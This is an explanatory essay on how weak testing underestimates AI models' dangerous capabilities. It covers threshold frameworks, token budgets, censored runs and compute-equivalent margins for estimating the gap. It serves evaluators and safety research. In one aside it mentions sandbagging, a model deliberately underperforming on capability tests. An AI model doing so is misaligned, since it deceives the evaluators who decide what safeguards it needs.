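# Under-elicitation as a One-Sided Error in Tests of AI Capability Thresholds

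## Why weak testing pushes capability scores one way

Under-elicitation is testing that draws less capability from an AI model than its later users could. It matters most when a developer or a government evaluator tests a model to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need special protection. A weak test then produces a low score, which makes the model look less dangerous.

### From a threshold to a verdict

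Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stricter safeguards once a model can do certain harmful things. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a commitment takes effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets out the whole process from test to decision. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

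OpenAI may not release a model at High to the public until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, and the company commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. If OpenAI decides that a model lacks the capability in question, these obligations do not apply, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, may recommend no further action. The decision also carries over to other models, so one mistake can affect a whole family of them. When OpenAI distils a model (trains a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tunes it or compresses it, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures if the original stayed below High, unless staff have reason to suspect a significant jump in capability.

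Nobody can score "meaningful help to a novice" directly, so OpenAI's testers run automated tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. For each test, they set in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. The advisory group considers the results with other evidence, such as how sound the methods were. It can also order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, for example a laboratory study or an attack exercise by human experts. If the automated scores are all below those set in advance, the group may stop without ordering a deep dive.

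The company reached the opposite verdict on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. In August 2026, it announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It made the designation on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), after expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, has since received the same designation. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cites the April 2025 version of the framework, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under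 way.

One working attack on a hardened browser shows that a model can build one, but a failed attempt shows only that it did not build one on that try, with the tools and computing power it had. Testers have to rely on failed attempts when they conclude that a model is below a capability threshold.

### Elicitation and the gap it leaves

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: writing better prompts, giving the model tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, wrapping the model in software that guides it through many steps, and letting several copies criticise one another. None of these retrains the model from scratch, yet the institute cites research in which the gains match those from using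 five to twenty times as much training compute.

A threshold concerns accessible capability, the performance that a stated class of users could get from the model with plausible effort. OpenAI takes the class from its threat model, and intends its tests to approximate what that adversary could extract. If a company plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the test should include fine-tuning, because outsiders could then retrain the model themselves. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that scores at large computing budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and scores at small ones about misuse by people with fewer means. The same model can be above a threshold for a state intelligence service and below it for a teenager, so a threshold that does not name its users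 does not define what is being tested.

The elicitation gap is accessible capability minus measured capability. If users could get 53% on a set of tasks and the tester got 38%, the gap is 15 points. Testing that leaves a positive gap is called under-elicitation. If the gap is large enough, the result is a false pass, meaning that a model is judged to be below the threshold when its accessible capability is above it.

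### How a test falls short

A weak prompt can lower a model's score. A tester who asks a bare question gets the model's default behavior, while a user who asks for a plan or breaks the job into parts often gets more. Missing tools also lower scores. A model that cannot run the code it writes cannot test it, but anyone using the model to attack a computer system will certainly let it run code.

A model also needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, cites the evaluation group Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once they have them. It also cites a 2024 finding by METR, another evaluator, that on certain multi-step tasks the choice of elicitation changed results far more than the choice of model version. Those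 models are now long out of date, so the size of the effect may be different for current ones, but it is harder to doubt that weak elicitation lowers scores.

A small inference budget can also lower scores. This budget is the compute a model may use on one attempt, usually counted in tokens, the small chunks of text that it reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, compare a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, because the model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. They put the publicly reported limit for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, at 64,000 tokens per attempt. They allowed 5 million, and scores on this and several other benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limits. Step limits, timeouts, a single chance to submit an answer and poor handling of long transcripts can lower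 scores in the same way.

Refusals are a different sort of shortfall, since the model may have the skill and decline to use it. A scorer who marks a refusal as a failure can mistake safety training for a lack of capability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of prompts designed to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI reports. A capability test run on that version would mostly measure the refusal training. For this reason OpenAI tests a version with a negligible refusal rate, and the capability charts it published for Astra come from a restricted-access configuration instead of the ordinary product. Other developers make similar promises with less to support them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks to one developer's commitment to overcome refusals and avoid underestimates through prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, because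 the developer never tied that effort to what real attackers would do.

Some thresholds concern people, and there the test may need human participants. The measure is then uplift, how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, and the score depends on who sits at the keyboard. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing they can afford. Participants who are weaker on these counts than the people the threshold has in mind will get less from the model than those people would. (A model could also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework treats that as a research problem of its own.)

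All of these shortfalls push the score the same way, and the reason has little to do with AI. A user who wants a result can try several set-ups and keep the one that works best. Let $S$ be the collection of set-ups (prompts, tools, scaffolds, budgets) within reach of the stated class of users, and $m(s)$ the average score that the model gets with set-up $s$. Then accessible capability is roughly

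$$A = \max_{s \in S} m(s).$$

The tester picks one set-up, $s_0$. If $s_0$ belongs to $S$, then $m(s_0) \le A$, because no member of a collection exceeds its maximum. McFadyen and colleagues cite work in which longer runs made models perform worse, so extra budget does not always raise the score. The inequality still holds, because users can stop a run early. A tester who lets the model run past its best point therefore gets a score below $A$, as does one who stops it too soon.

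The argument assumes that the tester stays within $S$ and that the scores count only genuine successes. A tester can step outside $S$, for example by giving hints that real users would lack or by removing refusals that no outsider could remove. Scores can also include false successes if the test questions leaked into the training data. So the error is mostly downward, but some errors raise scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate risk, partly because they examine single tools when a real project might chain several AI systems together. That doubt is mainly about the step from a score to real-world harm, so the scores themselves could still be too low.

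### A worked example

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50% of tasks solved on a benchmark of 100 independent tasks, and the model solves 38. The numbers are invented, but the procedure is ordinary.

The developer first allows for luck. Had the testers drawn another 100 tasks of the same kind, the model might have solved 35 or 42. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{100}} \approx 0.0485,$$

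or about 4.85 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 28.5% to 47.5%. The developer's rule is to pass a model, meaning to declare it below the threshold, if the upper limit of this interval is under 50%. At 47.5% this model passes.

How much protection does the rule give? A score of 40 out of 100 has an upper limit of 49.6% and passes; 41 has an upper limit of 50.6% and does not. So the rule passes any model that solves 40 tasks or fewer. Take a model whose accessible capability is 53%, just over the line, and suppose at first that the test is perfectly elicited, so that the model solves 53 tasks on average. The standard deviation of the number solved is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.53 \times 0.47} \approx 4.99$. Approximating the spread of results by a normal curve, and counting "40 or fewer" as everything below 40.5 because tasks come in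 whole numbers, gives

$$z = \frac{40.5 - 53}{4.99} \approx -2.50,$$

and a normal variable falls that far below its mean about 0.6% of the time. The developer would wrongly pass this model about once in 160 tests, which is what a cautious rule should achieve.

Now leave the model alone and weaken the test. Poor prompts and a small budget open a gap of 15 points, so the same model solves 38 tasks on average. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.38 \times 0.62} \approx 4.85$, and

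$$z = \frac{40.5 - 38}{4.85} \approx 0.52,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. The rule now clears a model that is over the line more often than not. The interval around the observed 38 does not even contain 53.

The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value and divides it into random and systematic error (JCGM, 2012). Random error varies unpredictably between repetitions, and its average is generally taken to be zero, so averaging reduces it. Systematic error stays constant or changes predictably, and an estimate of it is called bias. With accessible capability as the reference value, the bias in the example is 38 minus 53, or −15 points, which is the elicitation gap with its sign reversed. The standard error measures only random error, so the confidence interval does not account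 for this bias.

Developers who worry about a test's reliability often run more of it. The following example shows the effect of doing so with the same rule and the same model.

| Tasks | Most solved that still passes | 95% interval around a 38% score | False pass, no bias | False pass, 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 28.5% to 47.5% | 0.6% | 70% |
| 400 | 180 | 33.2% to 42.8% | 0.08% | 99.8% |
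| 1,000 | 469 | 35.0% to 41.0% | 0.006% | above 99.9999% |

Adding tasks makes a false pass less likely when scores are unbiased, but more likely when under-elicitation lowers them by 15 points. With that gap, a false pass is almost certain at 1,000 tasks. This happens because the rule's cut-off rises from 40% to 46.9% as the interval narrows, while the under-elicited score stays centred on 38%. Smaller gaps can have the same effect. For a model at 53%, any gap above 3 points puts the average score below the 50% threshold, and enough tasks will then make a false pass nearly certain.

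Repeating tasks helps no more than adding new ones. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times per condition, which is good practice and smooths out lucky and unlucky attempts. But all five attempts share one scaffold and one token limit, so if the limit is what stops the model, it stops all five.

### A known sign and an unknown size

A tester who knew that the gap was 15 points could add them back and reach the right verdict. Testers usually know the direction of the error but rarely its size. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It says it takes this uncertainty into account but gives no figure for it. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries helped to draw up, calls for better risk measurement to reduce uncertainty and the need for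 large safety margins, which implies that nobody can yet say how large the margins should be.

Evaluators cannot work out the size of the gap from the 38 solved tasks either. If the gap is 1 point, accessible capability is about 39% and the verdict is correct, but if it is 15 points, the verdict is a false pass. The test results are identical in both cases, so evaluators need evidence other than the score and its interval to tell them apart. They disagree about where that evidence could come from and what a developer may conclude without it.

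## Raise the testing effort until scores stop rising

The most direct way to find out whether a test was too weak is to run a stronger one and see whether the score rises. The AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its approach on this idea. In its July 2026 post *More compute, more capability*, it treats any score taken while performance is still climbing as a lower bound, and asks evaluators to report the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single number. Noam Brown called for the same curves in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, and for safety frameworks that allow for realistic high-compute use. Current practice falls short of this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published descriptions of test set-ups (benchmark papers, developers' system cards and leaderboards) and found that 42 gave no token limit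 and 47 gave no time limit.

On this view, a tester checking a model against a capability threshold raises the budget until the score levels off. If it levels off below the threshold, the model passes. If it is still rising at the largest budget the tester can pay for, the score alone cannot support a pass. In a survey of capability metrics for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham describes a common version in which the evaluator reports the score at a "practical plateau", and notes that this number does not exist if the score never levels off.

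### Building the curve

A tester does not need a separate test for every budget. Suppose run $i$ first produces a correct answer after $\kappa_i$ tokens, with $\kappa_i$ infinite if it never does. The curve at budget $t$ is then the share of the $N$ runs that had succeeded by that point:

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. One batch of runs with a limit of 10 million tokens therefore gives the score at 1 million, 2 million and every other smaller budget.

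The shortcut can be inaccurate because a model told it has only a million tokens may hurry more than it would at the start of a long run. For this reason, METR recommends telling agents their budget and scoring rule. It says that scores read off one long run match those from separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behavior does not depend on its expectations about the future. Nobody knows how large the effect is. If it is large, the early part of a curve taken from long runs is too low, and the curve looks too steep.

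### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues drew such curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment used six models, three successive versions each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team tested all six on FrontierMath (12 advanced mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (100 questions), TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 software repairs) and HealthBench (100 medical conversations marked against physicians' criteria). For cybersecurity, the team reused AISI's runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden string, and of five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

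Token limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million per attempt in the main experiment, and up to 100 million in cybersecurity, with five attempts per task in each condition. When a transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced its older parts with a summary written by the model (context compaction) so that the model could keep working. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the main runs it learned whether each answer was right, feedback that real users often lack. The team deliberately kept these methods simple to establish a lower bound on what simple techniques can elicit.

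The table compares the score at the top of each benchmark's usual published budget with the score at the largest budget the team tried. Its last column shows the average gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
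| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench gain looks negligible because the budget grew so little. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath. By contrast, HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times the usual budget. The averages also hide a lot of variation between models. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread between models is almost as large as the gain. FrontierMath also has only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so its average gain amounts to about one and a half problems.

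To decide whether a curve had flattened, the team measured its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

Dividing by 0.301 converts the gain from one doubling into points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million has $g_{\text{cap}} = 1.5/0.301 \approx 5$. The team counted a curve as flat if $g_{\text{cap}}$ was below 1, which means a gain of less than about 0.3 points in the last doubling.

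By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, apparently for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

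These labels are uncertain because a few runs decide each one. Each FrontierMath curve rests on 60 runs, and a single run that first succeeds between 5 and 10 million tokens adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A FrontierMath curve therefore counts as flat only if no run succeeded that late. If the runs were independent, zero late successes in 60 would still be compatible with a true late-success rate of almost 5%, so a curve that counts as flat could be gaining several points with every doubling of tokens. On TerminalBench, two late successes in 430 runs are enough to count as growth, although chance is an unlikely explanation when all six models show it.

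### What larger budgets did in cybersecurity

The clearest evidence for this view comes from cybersecurity, where AISI first noticed the pattern. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, compared models from before November 2025 with models from that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually give. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

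Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could carry it over a threshold. That works out at 5.4 points per doubling. Such a curve is a straight line with no plateau when plotted on a logarithmic token axis. It seems to flatten out on a linear axis because each doubling takes twice as many tokens as the last.

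The July post converts success rates into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. AISI estimates that the best current models have a horizon on its short cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

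Budgets matter so much here because longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its token use with the time a human would need. The relation follows a power law,

$$T = c\,h^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h$ is human time and $c$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, a task ten times longer needs ten times the tokens; with $\beta = 0.7$, it needs five times as many. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the tasks that decide a time horizon. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens.

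The same formula suggests that tokens were not the only obstacle. If they had been, twenty times the budget would have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold, since $\beta$ is at most 1, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. So the models also seem to fail some long tasks because they lack the skill, which is what a threshold test is meant to detect. The estimate of $\beta$ is uncertain, partly because the data include only tasks that some model solved within its limit. They leave out long tasks that need very many tokens, which may make the fitted line too shallow.

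The July post also reports larger gains on the public benchmarks than the paper does: about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. Part of the difference is the starting point. The post starts from 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues start from each benchmark's usual published budget. For TerminalBench that is 7.3 million, so their 1.3 points leave out any gain between 1 million and 7.3 million. The starting point cannot explain the difference on FrontierMath, where both comparisons run from 1 to 10 million tokens. The post is probably reporting relative growth there. The average FrontierMath score at 10 million tokens was 62.5%, so a gain of 11.7 points means a rise from about 51%, which is 23% of the starting score. The paper's figures apply to tests that used the most generous published limit, and the post's apply to tests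 that stopped at 1 million tokens.

### A run that hits its limit is a censored observation

In a medical study that ends after five years, the researchers do not know how long the surviving patients will live, only that it is more than five years. Statisticians call such data censored. A run that uses up 10 million tokens without an answer is also censored, because the tester cannot tell whether the model needed more tokens or would never have succeeded.

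Scoring such a run as a failure is correct if the question is whether the model succeeds within 10 million tokens, but wrong for any larger budget. The error can also be larger for some models than for others. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests circuit layout design, reports that GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. The limit had little bearing on Astra's score, but it may have lowered GLM-5.3 Flash's considerably.

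A fit can account for censoring, which happens when runs are stopped before they finish. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and 20 succeed. The tester then picks 40 of the 80 unfinished runs at random and lets them continue to 50 million tokens, and 10 of them succeed. Counting all the other runs as failures gives a score of 30%, but the 40 runs that the tester stopped early might have succeeded with more tokens. One in four of the continued runs succeeded, so the best estimate is that 20 of the 80 unfinished runs would succeed by 50 million tokens, which makes the score 40%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for survival data, relies on the same reasoning. The estimate is valid only if the tester picks the runs at random, because continuing only the promising ones would make the score too high.

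The more general method fits a curve $F(t)$ for the probability that a run succeeds within $t$ tokens, with $f(t)$ as its slope. It looks for the curve that makes the data most likely:

$$L = \prod_{\text{solved}} f(\kappa_i) \prod_{\text{stopped at limit}} \bigl(1 - F(c_i)\bigr).$$

A successful run contributes the probability of success at the point where it succeeded, while a run that stopped at its limit $c_i$ contributes only the probability of no success up to $c_i$.

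Neither method can show what happens beyond the largest budget tested. In the example, success was 20% at 2.5 million tokens and 40% at 50 million. If success keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of the budget, it reaches 55% at 500 million. A curve that levels off at 42% also passes through both points. With a threshold at 50%, the model crosses it on the first curve but not on the second, so the result depends on which shape the analyst assumes.

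AISI estimates its horizons by fitting a penalised logistic curve to success rates censored at each token budget. Each horizon therefore applies to one budget and does not predict the horizon at the next. The penalty keeps the fit stable when a model succeeds at nearly every task, which is a problem here. Cunningham's survey for METR quotes an earlier AISI remark that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The 14-hour figure probably depends on the penalty more than the 2-hour figure does, and AISI calls both rough.

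### Newer models gain more

A token limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. AISI finds that for models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If this is right, the elicitation gap will widen when testers keep the same limit from one model to the next, and a fixed correction factor would become too small.

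McFadyen and colleagues looked for the cause by splitting progress into reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts), reliability (how often it solves the tasks it can reach) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in the analysis and better reliability on all but HealthBench. Gains in efficiency were less consistent. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, the gains in reach came mostly on harder tasks, which small budgets cut off.

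The claim that newer models make better use of extra compute holds less widely than the claim that they score higher. The team correlated release date with how steeply a model's score rose with compute once it had started solving tasks. The correlation was 0.94 for capture-the-flag tasks and 0.6 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but between −0.07 and 0.2 on the other three benchmarks. Each main benchmark also included only six models. The trend has exceptions even where it is strong, as AISI mentions that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

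An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, seems to point the other way. Redwood measured the longest task that a model can probably finish for a fixed fraction of what a human would cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second, and found that progress at a fixed cost is just as fast. The two results can be reconciled because a budget set as a fraction of human cost grows with the task, whereas a limit of 2.5 million tokens is the same for a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one. Most testers use fixed token limits, which fall behind as tasks get longer.

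### When a flat curve is not a ceiling

Scores can stop rising because the model has reached its limit, as the rule assumes, or because the test set-up has. A token curve varies only the number of tokens, but users can change other parts of the set-up too.

To stop models from submitting the same answer repeatedly, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a second model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench run, so none came near the 10-million-token limit. It also ended more than 90% of no-feedback runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The flat parts of the score curves therefore show that models in this scaffold ran out of new answers, but not that more tokens would be useless to them.

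Splitting the token budget across several attempts can also raise scores when spending more tokens on one run would not. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average model solved 41.7% of questions in one run of 5 million tokens. With the same total divided among ten separate attempts, at least one attempt was right on 60.6% of questions. To benefit, a user would have to recognise the right answer among the ten. The newest models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

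*Interaction Scaling* (2026) demonstrates this more cleanly, though on a much smaller scale, with one older model (Claude Sonnet 4) and 15 hard coding tasks. When the model drew several answers and only the best was kept, it solved 80% of tasks with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, so a tester who tried only that method would have seen a plateau. A loop in which the model revised its work after feedback started lower, at 58%, but reached 93% at 5,000 tokens and at least 97.8% at 20,000.

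McFadyen and colleagues accept this limit. They used a single simple scaffold and read weak growth as a property of their protocol, not as proof that the model has reached its limit. A rising curve is therefore much stronger evidence than a flat one. If the curve is rising, the score is certainly too low for anyone with more compute. If it is flat, the tester has ruled out one explanation for a low score and still has to try other tools, scaffolds and ways of dividing the budget before trusting the score.

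### What it costs to keep going

In cybersecurity, long runs are still affordable. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a 50-million-token limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 runs, would cost about $3,550 per model. Longer runs would cost much more. AISI cites a benchmark in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software, work that would take an engineer weeks. At the rate of AISI's most expensive run, a billion tokens would cost up to $1,200, and 355 runs of that length would cost up to about $426,000.

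Larger budgets do not guarantee that scores will stop rising either. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept producing better solutions throughout, though their growth slowed after an early peak. The paper used Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for each loss. Taking more independent samples and keeping the best gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. According to Stanford lecture slides (2026), if models work for months, the only way to be sure what one can do after a month is to run it for a month.

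Testers therefore need a reason to stop while scores are still rising. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It falls as a larger budget produces the first successes, then rises as failed runs continue. AISI suggests that testing near the lowest point captures capability without overspending.

For a safety verdict, the budget with the lowest cost per success is a poor place to stop. In AISI's own illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If the success rate grows logarithmically with the budget and runs use their whole budget, the cost per success is lowest at about 2.9 million tokens, where the model succeeds about 8% of the time. A tester who stopped there would report 8% for a model that can reach 30%. That budget suits someone who wants many successes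 at the best price, but an attacker may need only one and be willing to pay more for it.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool, optstop, that saves money in a different way. It stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. It doesn't change how long each run lasts, so if the limit on each run is too small, the estimate would still be wrong. But the money saved could pay for fewer, longer runs.

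AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a low score is informative, by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing with more compute. Reach suits this question better than the average score because a threshold often concerns whether a model can do something at all. The paper's definition of reach, at least two successes, could miss a capability if a test allows only five attempts. A model that solves a task one time in ten would meet the definition in only about 8% of such tests, although an attacker who can try fifty times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

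Evaluators could save far more if they could predict high-budget performance from low-budget runs. AISI lists this as an open question and is working on methods, but any method will have to deal with two different curves fitting the same data.

A tester does not always have to raise effort until scores stop rising. If the threshold concerns people who could spend at most $100 per attempt, only the scores achievable within that budget matter. But the Stanford slides suggest that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so users may become able to afford longer runs while the model is still in use. A developer who tests only up to today's budget has to repeat the test as prices fall, or pay now for the runs that users will be able to afford later.

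## Estimate the gap and add a margin

A developer who cannot pay for the strongest possible test can estimate how much it would have raised the score, then add that amount to the measured score as a safety margin or subtract it from the threshold. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 10 points, a model passes only if the upper limit of its score is below 40%.

A developer could base the size of the margin on the before-and-after scores that researchers have published over the years when improving models that had already finished training. If such improvements have usually raised scores by a certain amount, the developer can assume that the ones its testers missed would raise them by about as much. The published gains are hard to pool, though, because they come from different benchmarks, and 5 extra points on a maths test are not the same as 5 extra points on a quiz.

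### A common unit for better elicitation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$, and the same model scores $p^*$ once it has a web browser. The next step is to estimate $C'$, the compute that a model without a browser would have needed to score $p^*$. The compute-equivalent gain is then

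$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

If the model without a browser would have needed five times the compute, the browser's gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated $C'$ entirely from other people's results. Where they could, they looked for a small model with the technique that outscored a larger model without it. In one study of maths word problems, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 answers to each problem, and a second model picked the most promising. This combination beat a 175-billion-parameter version without the technique. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26.

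In other cases they drew a trend line. On another maths benchmark, a model scored 72%, while a smaller one trained with about 200 times less compute scored 52%. Improving how the answer-checking model was trained added 8 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, those 8 points are equivalent to using $200^{8/20} \approx 8$ times the compute.

The survey covers five kinds of enhancement. The table gives one example of each.

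| Kind | Example | Gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which gets the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions and reflects on its failures | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
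| Choosing between solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 200 times |
| Better training data | A small model learns from explanations that a larger one wrote | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey exceed 5, and some exceed 20. Many were also cheap, with fine-tuning usually costing less than 1% as much as the original training. For GPT-4, whose training compute the survey puts at about $50 million, that would be under half a million dollars. Outsiders can therefore add many such improvements, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which a developer introduces protective measures at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous.

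### From a compute multiple back to points

A developer who wants to use one of these multiples has to turn it back into points on its own test. Under the same straight-line assumption, a gain of $G$ adds

$$M = b \log_{10} G$$

points, where $b$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in training compute adds on that test.

The survey gives one value for $b$. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on a question-answering benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had about ten times the training compute, so $b = 15$. For the model that solved 38 of 100 tasks, a gain of 5 adds $15 \times 0.70 \approx 10.5$ points, and a gain of 20 adds $15 \times 1.30 \approx 19.5$. The first gain brings the adjusted score to 48.5%, below the 50% threshold, and the second brings it to 57.5%, above the threshold.

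The maths benchmark has a flatter slope, with a 200-fold increase in compute adding 20 points, or about 8.7 points per tenfold increase. With this slope, the adjusted scores are 44.1% and 49.3%, both now below the threshold. The slope therefore matters about as much as the multiple, and a developer has to estimate it from earlier models on the same test. Davidson and colleagues had only two data points for the steeper slope and call the estimate they drew from it very uncertain.

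The upper limit of this model's interval is already 47.5%, which leaves only 2.5 points for a margin. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a 1.5-fold gain would use that up. Adding any of the four margins would change this model's result from a pass to a fail.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR tried to measure an elicitation gap directly. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks for AI agents, including small programming jobs, server repairs, estimation problems and research questions. None of the tasks had been used to build the agents. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off.

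The testers first kept the scaffold simple and changed only the model. GPT-4 with only its initial training solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30% (±6 points). METR reports the difference as 26 points, presumably because of rounding. METR's best agent gained about as much when the testers replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

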